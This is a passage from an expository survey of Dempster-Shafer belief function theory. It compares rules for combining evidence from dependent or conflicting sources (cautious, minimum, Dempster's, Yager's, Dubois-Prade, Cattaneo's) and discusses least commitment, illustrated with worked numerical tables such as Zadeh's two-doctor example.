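With commonalities, this would suggest taking the smaller value for each set, as for nested evidence. But the result may not correspond to a mass assignment. For example, if the first source is the example above and the second puts 0.3 on {b}, 0.5 on {a,c} and 0.2 on Ω, the smaller commonalities are 0.5 for {a}, 0.5 for {b}, 0.7 for {c}, and 0.2 for every larger set. These require masses of 0.3 on {a}, 0.3 on {b}, 0.5 on {c} and 0.2 on Ω, which add up to 1.3.

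The smaller weights always work:

w₁₂(A) = min(w₁(A), w₂(A)), for every A other than Ω.

This is because dividing the smaller of the two weights for each set by the first source's weight gives a ratio that is never above 1. The ratios are therefore the weights of a genuine piece of evidence, and adding it to the first source gives the combined belief. Kennes had used the same formula for belief functions with no weight above 1, and Denœux, following a suggestion by Smets, extended it to all belief functions with some mass on the frame.

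| Repeated witness | Weight on {a} | Belief in a |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Conjunctive rule | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Cautious rule | min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.6 |

The cautious rule is idempotent, and the order of the sources doesn't matter. It also counts shared evidence only once. If two sources each combine the same evidence with private evidence of their own, the rule gives the shared evidence combined with the cautious combination of the private evidence. For the two newspapers, it gives a weight of 0.4 × min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.2 and a belief of 0.8. This is below the correct 0.84 because the rule doesn't distinguish private evidence from shared evidence, so it also drops the weaker private evidence.

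The protection works only if both sources assign the shared evidence to the same set. Suppose the witness said "b", but one newspaper prints "a or b" and the other "b or c". Each report has a weight of 0.4, but on different sets, so the rule keeps both weights and combines the reports as if they were independent. Like Dempster's rule, it puts 0.36 on {b}, 0.24 on each pair and 0.16 on Ω. The witness's own testimony would have put 0.6 on {b} and 0.4 on Ω.

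Denœux also defined a bold disjunctive rule for overlapping sources when at least one of them is reliable. It applies the same minimum to weights derived from the complements of the focal sets.

### When the cautious rule is not cautious

When a weight exceeds 1, the cautious rule can raise a belief even if the other source is vacuous and so provides no information. For example, masses of 0.3 on {a,b}, 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.2 on Ω give weights of 0.4 on {a,b}, 0.286 on {b,c} and 1.75 on {b}. When the cautious rule combines these masses with a vacuous source, it lowers the weight on {b} to 1. The set {b} then receives a mass of 0.43, so the belief in b rises from 0 to 0.43.

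Denœux shows that combining a belief function with the vacuous assignment leaves the function unchanged only if none of its weights exceeds 1. In the first section's example, only the empty set has a weight above 1, and a normalised version of the rule, which rescales the result, returns the original masses. Rescaling doesn't restore the original masses when a non-empty set such as {b} has a weight above 1. Denœux argues that such cases are rare in practice, because nested evidence has no weights above 1, and neither do the belief functions that come from the generalized Bayesian theorem or from partly trusted experts.

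The cautious rule can give a more committed result than the conjunctive rule. In an example by Frédéric Pichon, one source puts 0.4 on {a,b}, 0.4 on {b,c} and 0.2 on the frame, which has five possible answers. The other puts 0.4 on {b,d}, 0.4 on {b,e} and 0.2 on the frame. Each has a weight of 1.8 on {b}. The conjunctive rule multiplies these weights to get 3.24, which leaves a belief of 0.64 in b, while the cautious rule keeps 1.8 and gives a belief of 0.8. Denœux accepts that the weight ordering severely restricts the possible results and may exclude less committed ones. He presents this as a trade-off for a rule that is easy to compute and always gives a single result.

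The weights also require some mass on the frame, so the rule doesn't apply to ordinary probabilities. Denœux suggests adding a tiny mass there, since nobody is certain that a coin is perfectly balanced, but the result can then depend on how much is added to each source. Suppose the sources give a, b and c probabilities of (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and (0.10, 0.65, 0.25). If both get the same tiny mass on the frame, the normalised rule approaches probabilities proportional to each answer's larger value, or about (0.38, 0.45, 0.17). If the second source's mass is ten times the first's, the result approaches the first source alone, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), so the most probable answer changes from b to a however small both masses are.

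### Can a rule ignore both repetition and silence?

If we repair the rule so that vacuous evidence has no effect, and keep it weight-based, it can't be less committed than the conjunctive rule. This follows from the theorem of Pichon and Denœux in the section on Dempster's rule.

A more cautious rule takes the smaller weight when neither weight is above 1, and multiplies the weights otherwise. Vacuous evidence then has no effect, and neither does a repeated witness, but the rule can produce a negative mass, which isn't allowed. Suppose we combine the earlier example, with weights of 1/3 on {a,b} and {a,c} and 1.8 on {a}, with itself. The repaired rule keeps 1/3 on the pairs but multiplies 1.8 by itself to get 3.24. The pairs alone would put a mass of 4/9 on {a}, and the weight of 3.24 changes this to 3.24 × 4/9 − 2.24 = −0.8.

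The theorem also implies that no such rule is idempotent, since combining a weight of 0.4 with itself gives at most the product, 0.16. A rule based on weights must therefore either change a belief when the same evidence is repeated or sometimes change it when a source offers no evidence.

The choice of combination rule depends on which mistake we fear more. If the sources are known to be distinct, there is no reason to give up a rule that keeps vacuous evidence neutral. The cautious rule is safer when the sources may be copies, as long as no weight exceeds 1, which is easy to check.

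### Extending the minimum rule

Destercke and Dubois take a different route, starting from possibility theory. They object to the weight ordering because, as noted earlier, it doesn't reduce to ordinary specificity for nested evidence. Their example uses two possibility distributions on four answers:

| | v4 | v3 | v2 | v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| π₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

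π₁ is lower everywhere except at v4, where both are 1, so it is more specific. For nested evidence, however, the weights are ratios of successive degrees. The weight on {v4} is 0.6 for π₁ and 1 for π₂, but on {v3,v4} it is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for π₁ and 0.8 for π₂. The weight ordering therefore doesn't rank them, and Destercke and Dubois see no clear intuition for this.

The cautious rule doesn't reproduce the minimum rule. For π₁ = (1, 0.7, 0.2) and π₂ = (1, 0.4, 0.5) over (a, b, c), the minimum is (1, 0.4, 0.2). The cautious rule keeps the smaller weight for each set, which is 0.5 for {a}, 0.286 for {a,b} and 0.8 for {a,c}. The plausibility of c is then 0.5 × 0.286 ≈ 0.14, lower than either source gives it.

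To avoid this, Destercke and Dubois require that the combined contour function be the minimum of the two sources' contour functions. No joint mass assignment can give an answer a higher plausibility than this minimum, so the requirement is a form of least commitment. It also implies idempotence. If one source is a specialisation of the other, the combination is the more specialised source.

Some pairs of sources can't meet the requirement. An example is the pair that the plausibility and commonality orderings ranked in opposite ways, where m₁ has 0.5 on {v2} and 0.5 on {v1,v2,v3}, and m₂ has 0.5 on {v2,v3} and 0.5 on {v1,v2}. Both have the contour function (0.5, 1, 0.5), so their combination should have it too. But both of m₂'s sets contain v2, so m₁'s mass on {v2} stays there. If a part x of m₁'s other half is intersected with {v2,v3} and the rest with {v1,v2}, the result is 0.5 on {v2},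 x on {v2,v3} and 0.5 − x on {v1,v2}. The plausibilities of v3 and v1 are then x and 0.5 − x, which sum to 0.5, so they can't both be 0.5.

Destercke and Dubois respond by accepting a family of results. In the example, x = 0 gives v1 its full 0.5 and x = 0.5 does the same for v3, so together the two results meet the requirement. They prove that the set of least committed combinations always meets it, whether combinations are compared by specialisation, plausibility, commonality or contour function. One combination per answer is enough, because we can reach the minimum for any single answer by pairing the focal sets that contain it with one another as far as possible. They conclude that no idempotent rule is canonical outside the nested case without further assumptions about the dependence.

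### Choosing one member of the family

A family is awkward to work with, so Destercke and Dubois return to the criterion they had proposed with Chojnacki, the largest expected cardinality. Applying it takes a single linear programme. Any combination that meets the contour requirement also has the largest expected cardinality, because expected cardinality is the sum of the contour function. Pairing large focal sets with large ones and small with small, as the minimum rule does, helps to find the maximum.

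They compare this method with Denœux's on one of his examples. The first source puts 0.3 on {a,b}, 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.2 on Ω, and the second puts 0.3 on {b}, 0.4 on {b,c} and 0.3 on Ω.

| Rule | {b} | {a,b} | {b,c} | Ω | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.48 |
| Largest expected cardinality | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

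The cautious result is a specialisation of the last row, obtained by moving 0.3 from {b,c} to {b} and 0.12 from Ω to {a,b}. No joint mass assignment produces it. For {b} to get 0.6, all of the first source's mass on {a,b} would have to be paired with the second's {b,c}, leaving nothing on {a,b}, where the cautious result also puts mass. The cautious rule therefore gives a belief that no dependence between the two sources would justify, which is a serious fault if the aim is to allow for unknown dependence.

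Maximizing expected cardinality doesn't always give a unique answer. Even here, masses of 0.3 on {b}, 0.1 on {a,b}, 0.4 on {b,c} and 0.2 on Ω also give 1.9, and in the counterexample with m₁ and m₂, every x gives 1.5. If we split v1 into two more detailed answers, the set {v1,v2} grows and the criterion selects x = 0. This makes v3 impossible, although both sources gave it a plausibility of 0.5 and neither provided new evidence about it. Keeping the whole family avoids this arbitrary choice but leaves us with several belief functions.

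### A new rule for all belief functions

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, propose an idempotent rule that doesn't require mass on the frame. They split a mass assignment into parts that we can combine separately:

- the mass on the empty set;
- the possibility distribution that is least committed for its betting probabilities, as in the section on possibility measures;
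- a number from 0 to 1 for each larger set, based on how much mass would pass through that set if we shared masses out one step at a time until they reached single answers.

Taking the minimum of the last two parts gives a valid mass assignment, with any shortfall from full possibility placed on the empty set. Vacuous evidence has no effect. Pichon and Denœux's result doesn't rule this out, because the numbers being minimized are not Smets's weights.

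For ordinary probabilities the method is the one described earlier for combining two people's betting rates. Zhou and colleagues use the two distributions from the discussion of tiny masses above:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Second source | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.191 | 0.678 | 0.130 |
| New rule, before rescaling | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
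| New rule, rescaled | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.233 |

Before rescaling, the new rule assigns a mass of 0.25 to the empty set. It favours b less strongly than Dempster's rule does, which suits sources that may overlap. But it gives b a plausibility of 0.475, although b's plausibility under the first source is only 0.30. No joint mass assignment could produce this increase, so the result is not a specialisation of the first source. The rule is cautious only under an ordering defined on the components it uses.

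It also does not always reproduce the minimum rule. For the distributions (1, 0.7, 0.2) and (1, 0.4, 0.5), it gives the same betting probabilities as the minimum rule, but it puts a small mass on {c} alone, which neither source supports.

### Vague evidence and uncertain evidence

Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, argues that the right way to combine evidence depends on what kind of evidence the numbers describe. If a fully reliable witness tells us that John is tall, the evidence is vague, and a possibility distribution describes how well each height fits the word "tall". If several messages of doubtful reliability point to nested sets of heights, the numbers may be the same, but they describe chances.

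If the earlier distributions (1, 0.7, 0.2) and (1, 0.4, 0.5) come from independent sources and the evidence is vague, we multiply the degrees to get (1, 0.28, 0.1), whose masses are 0.72 on {a}, 0.18 on {a,b} and 0.1 on Ω. If the evidence is uncertain, we use Dempster's rule, which gives 0.7 on {a}, 0.2 on {a,b}, 0.02 on {a,c} and 0.08 on Ω. The two results have the same contour function but different masses. For vague evidence from dependent and possibly redundant sources, Denœux considers the minimum of the degrees more useful than their product.

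A random fuzzy set can represent both kinds of evidence. As in Shafer's comparison, chance picks the code, but the decoded message may now be a fuzzy set. Denœux (2022) develops this into a general theory, in which a single product-intersection rule extends both Dempster's rule and the product of possibility distributions. The rule assumes independence, so repeating a vague statement strengthens it. For example, (1, 0.7, 0.2) combined with itself becomes (1, 0.49, 0.04). The minimum would avoid this, but rescaling after each minimum usually makes the result depend on the order of the sources, which doesn't happen with products.

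Recent work on these models mostly still assumes that sources are independent. In a 2026 conference paper, Denœux uses random simulation to combine independent random fuzzy sets for which no explicit formula exists. *Combination of Dependent Gaussian Random Fuzzy Numbers* drops the independence assumption for Gaussian random fuzzy numbers, which generalise normally distributed variables. It gives formulas for combining any number of sources, using a correlation matrix to describe their dependence. *Combining partially independent belief functions* estimates how independent the sources are and uses the estimate to choose or adjust the combination rule.

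These methods use information about the dependence instead of combining the sources cautiously. This is better when the information exists, as when two sensors have a long record of readings. They don't help with two experts who have left no such record, a point Destercke and Dubois make about an earlier method based on correlations.

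## What should be done when two sources conflict?

When two sources have some disjoint focal sets, the choice of joint mass assignment also determines how much they conflict. The least specific assignment can be the one with the most conflict.

Suppose the frame is {a,b}. One source puts mass 0.6 on {a}, another puts 0.7 on {b}, and each puts the rest on the frame. Let x be the joint mass on the pair ({a},{b}). These sets are disjoint, so x is the conflict. The remaining joint mass is 0.6 − x on {a}, 0.7 − x on {b} and x − 0.3 on the frame. None of these can be negative, so x can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

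| Conflict x | {a} | {b} | {a,b} | {a}, rescaled | {b}, rescaled | {a,b}, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 0.42 (Dempster's rule) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.310 | 0.483 | 0.207 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

After rescaling, x = 0.6 gives the least committed result under all five orderings. This result is less committed than the source for b alone, which had 0.7 on {b}. Without rescaling, x = 0.3 gives the least committed result under the plausibility ordering.

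The two methods give opposite results because they treat mass on the empty set differently. Raising x by 0.1 takes 0.1 from each of {a} and {b}, and adds 0.1 to both the frame and the empty set. Before rescaling, the plausibilities of a and b stay at 0.3 and 0.4, since the frame gains what each single answer loses. Only the plausibility of {a,b} changes. It is 1 − x, so more conflict means more commitment. After rescaling, the plausibility of {a,b} returns to 1, while those of a and b become 0.3/(1 − x) and 0.4/(1 − x). Both rise with x, so more conflict now means less commitment. The commonality ordering selects x = 0.6 with or without rescaling, as does the minimum rule of possibility theory.

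In Shafer's comparison with coded messages, x = 0.6 means that whenever one sender's message is "a", the other's is "b". Destercke and Dubois describe rescaling as restoring the assumption that the sources are reliable and treating the conflict as noise. Reliable sources can't contradict each other, so it is strange to choose x = 0.6 and then rescale, since this assumes as many contradictions as possible and then rules them all out.

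### Minimising the conflict first

Cattaneo's rule first finds the joint assignments with the least conflict, then chooses among them the one with the highest nonspecificity. In the example, minimizing conflict already determines x = 0.3, so the second step has no effect. The result is an ordinary probability distribution, with 0.429 for a and 0.571 for b.

Cattaneo proved that the least possible conflict is the largest excess of one source's belief over the other's plausibility:

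least conflict = max (Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A)), over all sets A.

For A = {a}, this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The conflict can't be smaller, because the first source's mass inside A avoids conflict only when paired with sets that overlap A, and the second source has only Pl₂(A) on such sets. Some joint assignment reaches this limit. The proof starts from an assignment with the least conflict, in which no two pairs can exchange partners and reduce the conflict. If A is the union of the first source's sets that occur in conflicting pairs, the excess for this A equals the conflict.

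Cattaneo's reason for minimising conflict is that it lets us keep more of what we believed before. If the conflict is c, the combined belief in any set A is at least

(Bel₁(A) − c) / (1 − c),

and the same holds for Bel₂(A). At most c of the mass that a source had inside A can end up on the empty set, and the rest stays inside A. In the example, belief in a falls from 0.6 to 0.429 if c = 0.3, and to 0 if c = 0.6. If c = 0, no belief falls. Cattaneo's formula shows that we can keep every earlier belief exactly when Bel₁(A) is at most Pl₂(A) for every A. If we read masses as bounds on a probability, this means that at least one probability distribution is compatible with both sources.

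Dempster's rule can lower beliefs even when the sources agree perfectly. Suppose both give a, b and c the probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The products for different answers sum to 0.585, which goes to the empty set, and after rescaling, b has probability 0.217 instead of 0.30. The least possible conflict here is zero, and Cattaneo's rule returns the original probabilities. This supports Martin's remark in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that the mass on the empty set is not really a conflict, although people usually call it one.

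The choice between Dempster's rule and the least-conflict combination matters when we test a hypothesis. Cattaneo shows that belief in a hypothesis falls as its prediction conflicts more with the observations. Suppose we believe to degree 0.8 in a hypothesis that predicts heads and tails with probability 0.5 each, and our observations support exactly those probabilities. Dempster's rule still gives a conflict of 0.5 between prediction and observation. Weighted by the 0.8, this gives c = 0.4, and belief in the hypothesis drops to (0.8 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.67, even though its prediction matched the observations. With the least possible conflict, which is zero here, belief stays at 0.8.

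A drawback of minimising conflict is that the result can depend on the order in which the sources are combined. Suppose a newspaper report puts 0.6 on {a}, a second newspaper repeats it, and another report puts 0.6 on {b}. If we combine the two copies first, Cattaneo's rule keeps 0.6 on {a}, and adding the report for b gives 0.5 to each answer. If we first combine one copy with the report for b, each answer again gets 0.5, but adding the other copy then gives 0.556 to a and 0.444 to b.

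Any idempotent rule that picks a joint assignment and rescales gives results that can depend on the order of combination. Suppose one report puts mass α, above one half, on {a} and another puts the same mass on {b}. Combining them gives each answer the same belief β, which is at most one half. If the order didn't matter, adding the report for a again would change nothing. But belief in b can stay at β after rescaling only if this step produces no conflict. Without conflict no belief falls, so β would have to be at least α, which is impossible because α is above one half. Cattaneo adds that minimising conflict is also incompatible with combining sources in any order. He suggests combining all the sources at once, which gives 0.5 to each answer here. The argument depends on rescaling, since the minimum rule of possibility theory, which doesn't rescale, is idempotent and works in any order.

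Destercke and Dubois call the case for minimising conflict "questionable", because less conflict can mean more precision. Their example has seven possible answers, v0 to v6:

- One source puts 0.5 on {v1,v2} and 0.5 on {v0,v1,v2,v3,v4}.
- The other puts 0.5 on {v4} and 0.5 on {v2,v3,v4,v5,v6}.

We can avoid all conflict by pairing {v1,v2} with the second source's large set, and {v4} with the first source's large set. This gives 0.5 each to v2 and v4, and makes v3 impossible, although both sources gave it a plausibility of 0.5. The minimum rule instead puts 0.5 on {v2,v3,v4} and 0.5 on the empty set.

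Both results are cautious in some sense. Cattaneo's keeps the belief of 0.5 in {v1,v2} and the belief of 0.5 in v4. The minimum rule keeps neither, but it adds no evidence against v3. Minimum specificity is about not adding beliefs and does not cover giving them up. Cattaneo's ranking of the two aims is therefore an extra premise, which is reasonable only if we trust both sources.

### Zadeh's example

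Zadeh's best-known objection to Dempster's rule appeared in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis (A) a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour (C) a probability of 0.01. The other gives concussion (B) 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01.

| | {B}: 0.99 | {C}: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| {A}: 0.99 | ∅: 0.9801 | ∅: 0.0099 |
| {C}: 0.01 | ∅: 0.0099 | {C}: 0.0001 |

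The conflict between the two doctors is 0.9999. Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1, which makes a tumour certain even though each doctor gave it a mass of only 0.01. Smarandache, in *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules*, replaces 0.01 with any small positive number and gets the same result.

Choosing a different joint assignment doesn't help. The lowest possible conflict is 0.99, which leaves 0.01 on a tumour, and rescaling turns that into certainty too. Smets's rule leaves 0.9999 on the empty set, but its betting probabilities are the same as Dempster's, so a tumour still gets probability 1.

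Other rules reassign the conflicting mass. Yager's rule assigns all of it to the whole frame. Dubois and Prade's 1988 rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that produced it, so the 0.9801 from A and B goes to {A,B}.

| Rule | {C} | {A,B} | {A,C} | {B,C} | Frame | Yager's index | Plausibility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
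| Yager | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Dempster's result is as specific as possible, and Yager's is almost complete ignorance. Dubois and Prade's result lies between them. It is a specialisation of Yager's because every union is a subset of the frame.

Dempster's rule assumes that two contradictory messages can't occur together. Yager's rule assumes nothing about such a pair, so both messages may be wrong. Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that at least one is right, and the union of the two messages is the least specific set that this assumption allows. Minimum specificity can therefore justify either Yager's rule or Dubois and Prade's, depending on what we assume about the doctors. Specificity alone favours Yager's rule, but that rule makes a tumour fully plausible and so discards the one point on which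 the doctors agreed, that a tumour is unlikely. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps that point, which seems better unless we suspect that both doctors are wrong.

The two rules give the same result when the frame has only two answers. If we multiply the masses from the sources for a and b above, both rules assign 0.18 to {a}, 0.28 to {b} and 0.54 to the frame.

The result of Yager's rule can depend on the order in which we combine the sources. Suppose a third doctor agrees exactly with the first. If we combine the first two doctors and then add the third, meningitis gets a mass of 0.99. If we combine the two who agree and then add the doctor who suspects concussion, 0.98 goes to the whole frame. We can avoid this by storing the unnormalised conjunctive result and moving the conflict only at the end, as Smarandache notes for rules of this type. Dubois and Prade's rule can lose mass if we later rule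 out an answer. Suppose two sources put 0.3 and 0.4 on C, and we then learn that C is impossible. The union of C with itself is still C, which is now empty, so the rule has no non-empty set to which it can assign the product of 0.12.

### In defence of Dempster's rule

If both doctors are entirely reliable, their reports do imply a tumour, because the first gives concussion a plausibility of 0 and the second gives meningitis a plausibility of 0. The mistake would then be in the zeros, which few doctors would defend.

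Allowing each doctor a 1% chance of being unreliable changes the result greatly. If we put 0.01 of each doctor's mass on the frame and multiply the rest by 0.99, Dempster's rule gives about 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and 0.015 to a tumour.

*Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* credits a similar reanalysis to a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni. R Project's *Zadeh Example* remodels the problem so that meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and "meningitis or concussion" is about 50 times as plausible as a tumour.

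Critics reply that this changes the problem instead of solving it. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, makes this objection to Haenni and adds that the mistake is to exclude meningitis and concussion because of the zeros. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* agrees that we should check the conflict before trusting the result, but argues that no theory specifies beforehand how much conflict is too much. Discounting, as the added doubt is called, also gives no guidance when we can't assess the sources' reliability.

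The defence is logically sound, but a rule whose answer drops from 1 to 0.015 when we add 1% of doubt is hard to use safely, because nobody can specify reliability that exactly. Even with this doubt added, the conflict is still 0.98.

Zadeh drew a stronger conclusion. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from 1986, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) represent the two sources as two columns of one table and argue that we can combine them only if some such table has no conflict between its columns. In the terms used here, the least possible conflict must be zero. This rules out combining the doctors, the sources for a and b, and any two different probability distributions. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) replied that the restriction comes from Zadeh's way of modelling masses and doesn't affect Dempster's rule in a model that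 treats masses as conditional distributions over sets.

### Choosing what to assume about the sources

The rules differ in what they assume about the sources, so we could choose the assumption first and then use the rule that follows from it. *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion* (Pichon, Destercke and Burger) does this for cases where we know little about the sources except that they are distinct.

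How to combine sources depends on whether we assume they are relevant and truthful. If a relevant and truthful source reports that the answer is in A, we accept A. If the source is irrelevant, we learn nothing, and if it is relevant but untruthful, the answer is outside A. Assuming that all the sources are relevant and truthful gives the conjunctive rule. Assuming that all are truthful and at least one is relevant gives the disjunctive rule.

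Pichon and colleagues measure the consistency of a combined belief by the highest plausibility it gives any single answer before rescaling. A weaker assumption never lowers the consistency, because the result under the stronger assumption is a specialisation of the result under the weaker one, and specialisation can't raise a plausibility. But weaker assumptions also give less specific results. Pichon and colleagues object to both extremes, because they consider a specific but inconsistent result untrustworthy and a consistent but vague one indecisive.

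Their procedure has three steps:

1. List the assumptions from the strongest to the weakest, starting with the one behind the conjunctive rule.
2. Choose a threshold for consistency. They consider any value above 0.5 reasonable and 0.8 a good compromise.
3. Go down the list and stop at the first assumption that reaches the threshold.

Suppose one source puts a mass of 0.5 on {x1}, another puts 0.2 on {x1,x2}, and a third puts 0.6 on {x3}, and each puts the rest of its mass on the whole frame {x1,x2,x3}.

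| Relevant sources | ∅ | {x1} | {x1,x2} | {x3} | {x1,x3} | Frame | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| At least two | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 1 |
| At least one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure stops at "at least two". Minimum specificity alone would lead to the last row, where the sources give no information. Pichon and colleagues reverse the principle at this stage by choosing the most specific assumption that is consistent enough, so only the consistency threshold makes the procedure cautious.

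In Zadeh's example, the conjunctive rule gives a consistency of 0.0001. Assuming that at least one doctor is relevant raises it to 0.99 and gives the same masses as Dubois and Prade's rule. However, the result depends on which assumptions are on the list. If the list contains only increasing degrees of doubt, applied equally to both doctors, consistency reaches the threshold of 0.8 only when we consider each doctor less than 20% reliable. About 0.64 of the mass is then on the whole frame, which is a much vaguer result from the same reports and threshold.

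Pichon and colleagues also applied the procedure to an international comparison of computer codes for nuclear safety. Ten participants estimated a peak temperature in a reactor experiment, and nobody knew which of them were reliable. The possible temperatures were divided into six ranges.

| Relevant participants | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All ten | 0.19 |
| At least nine | 0.81 |
| At least eight | 1 |

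The fourth and fifth ranges were the most plausible in every case. Pichon and colleagues like that non-specialists can understand the assumption, for example that eight of the ten participants are reliable.

Some assumptions, such as doubting only the first source and doubting only the second, usually cannot be ranked by specificity. If two such assumptions reach the threshold, Pichon and colleagues suggest taking the more consistent one, comparing the results by a numerical index, or choosing the result closest to the original reports.

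## When does the principle give no answer, or a doubtful one?

Ties can arise even with a single expert, when several belief functions fit the same statements equally well. This matters in practice because *Methods for building belief functions* (Denœux, 2019) presents finding the least (or most) committed belief function that meets given constraints as one of two main ways to build one.

Suppose an urn holds balls of three colours, u1, u2 and u3, and an expert knows only that no colour makes up more than half of the balls. Someone will draw one ball. Any two colours together make up at least half, so the expert states a belief of 0.5 in each pair of colours.

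Moral and de Campos show that minimum specificity has no single solution for these three beliefs. Let S be the total mass on single colours. Each pair then gets 0.5 minus the masses on its two colours, and U gets S − 0.5. No mass can be negative, so S is at least 0.5. Yager's index is 0.75 + (S − 0.5)/3, which is lowest at S = 0.5, however we divide that 0.5 among the colours. Each pair then has the same mass as the colour it leaves out. Giving the whole 0.5 to one colour produces three extreme solutions:

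| Solution | Mass on a single colour | Mass on a pair | Yager's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {u1}: 0.5 | {u2,u3}: 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | {u2}: 0.5 | {u1,u3}: 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | {u3}: 0.5 | {u1,u2}: 0.5 | 0.75 |

Every mixture of the three also scores 0.75. The other indices don't break the tie, since every solution has nonspecificity 0.5 and expected cardinality 1.5. The orderings don't break it either, because all the solutions have the contour function (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a solution with less mass on one colour has more on another.

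### Averaging the tied solutions

Moral and de Campos reply by averaging the extreme solutions, which they call the symmetry principle. The average puts 1/6 on each colour and 1/6 on each pair, so it is symmetric in the colours, like the expert's statements.

However, the average gives each colour a belief of 1/6, although the expert has no evidence that the urn contains any balls of colour u1. An urn with half its balls of colour u2 and half of colour u3 fits everything the expert said.

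Averaging can also give a different answer after the expert adds a constraint that the first answer already satisfies. Suppose the expert now says that the belief in u1 is at least 1/6, which is true of the average. This rules out some of the tied solutions, and the average of the remaining extremes gives u1 a belief of 5/18, or about 0.28. The change violates a principle called obstinacy, under which learning something that a conclusion already satisfies should not change the conclusion. Jaeger (2013) discusses obstinacy in *Measure Selection*, a paper from the late 1990s about rules that choose a probability distribution from a family. Taking the centre of the family violates obstinacy there too.

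Averaging is even harder to combine with Hsia's principle, because the average of two belief functions that are as uncommitted as the data permit may be more committed than necessary.

### Why no belief function fits the urn exactly

The theory of imprecise probability explains the problem. It represents the expert's knowledge by all the probability distributions that meet the constraints, and gives each set of colours the lowest probability it has under any of them. Here, that lowest probability is 0 for a single colour, 0.5 for a pair and 1 for U. If we convert these bounds into masses as we do beliefs, each pair gets 0.5. The three pairs add up to 1.5, so U must get −0.5. *On the selection of an optimal outer approximation* (Miranda, Montes and Vicig, 2021) explains that lower bounds form a belief function only if none of their masses is negative.

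We can picture the family as a triangle whose corners are the three urns that contain two colours in equal parts. Each extreme solution in the table corresponds to one side. The first, for example, fixes the probability of u1 at 0.5. The averaged solution corresponds to a hexagon that cuts off the corners and covers two thirds of the triangle. All the tied solutions therefore exclude some urns that the expert considers possible.

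The same thing happened with the beliefs of 0.6 in {a,b,c} and 0.7 in {a,b,d} on a frame of eight answers, where Hsia's principle had no solution. The lowest probabilities are 0.3 for {a,b} and 0.7 for {a,b,c,d}, which require a mass of −0.3 on {a,b,c,d}.

Destercke and Dubois note that imprecise probability has its own version of least commitment, called natural extension. It keeps the lower bounds themselves, so it gives a single answer whenever the constraints are consistent. On this view, the difficulty with the urn comes from requiring the result to be a belief function, not from caution itself.

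Asking the expert for more beliefs, as Moral and de Campos recommend in other cases, doesn't remove the difficulty. An expert who knows only that no colour exceeds one half could reasonably state a belief of 0 in each colour. But the three beliefs of 0.5 require the masses on single colours to add up to at least 0.5, so no belief function fits all of the expert's statements. We would have to tell the expert that they are inconsistent, although many urns satisfy them.

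Possibility measures don't help either. A certainty of 0.5 in each pair of colours limits each colour to a possibility of 0.5, so no colour is fully possible. The statements then contradict each other to degree 0.5, and no conclusion can be drawn from them.

### Giving up some belief instead

Another approach is to lower some of the stated beliefs. Montes, Miranda and Vicig, in *Outer Approximations of Coherent Lower Probabilities Using Belief Functions*, look for a belief function that gives each set at most its lower bound and keeps the total reduction in belief as small as possible. This is again a linear programme, with the masses as unknowns.

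For the urn, the single colours get no mass, and the three pairs share a mass of 1, with at most 0.5 on each. Every such division loses 0.5 in total, so there are again infinitely many solutions. For example, two pairs could keep 0.5 each while the third gets nothing, or each pair could get 1/3.

Miranda and colleagues tested several ways of choosing among such solutions. One was to take the solution with the highest specificity, because a good approximation should lose as little information as possible. In their example with four answers, x1 to x4, the lower bound is 0.5 for {x1,x3}, {x1,x4}, {x2,x3}, {x2,x4} and every set of three, and 0 for every other set except the frame. The nearest belief functions put α on each of {x1,x4} and {x2,x3}, and 0.5 − α on each of {x1,x3} and {x2,x4}, for any α from 0 to 0.5. All the focal sets have two members, so Yager's index is 0.5 and nonspecificity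 is 1 for every α.

Miranda and colleagues also tried other distances and requirements to preserve the order of the original bounds, but these could leave several solutions or none. The only method that always gave a unique solution picks the belief function with the smallest sum of squared losses among those with the smallest total loss. It gives α = 0.25 in their example, and 1/3 on each pair for the urn. They prefer this method, although they find squared losses harder to interpret than total loss.

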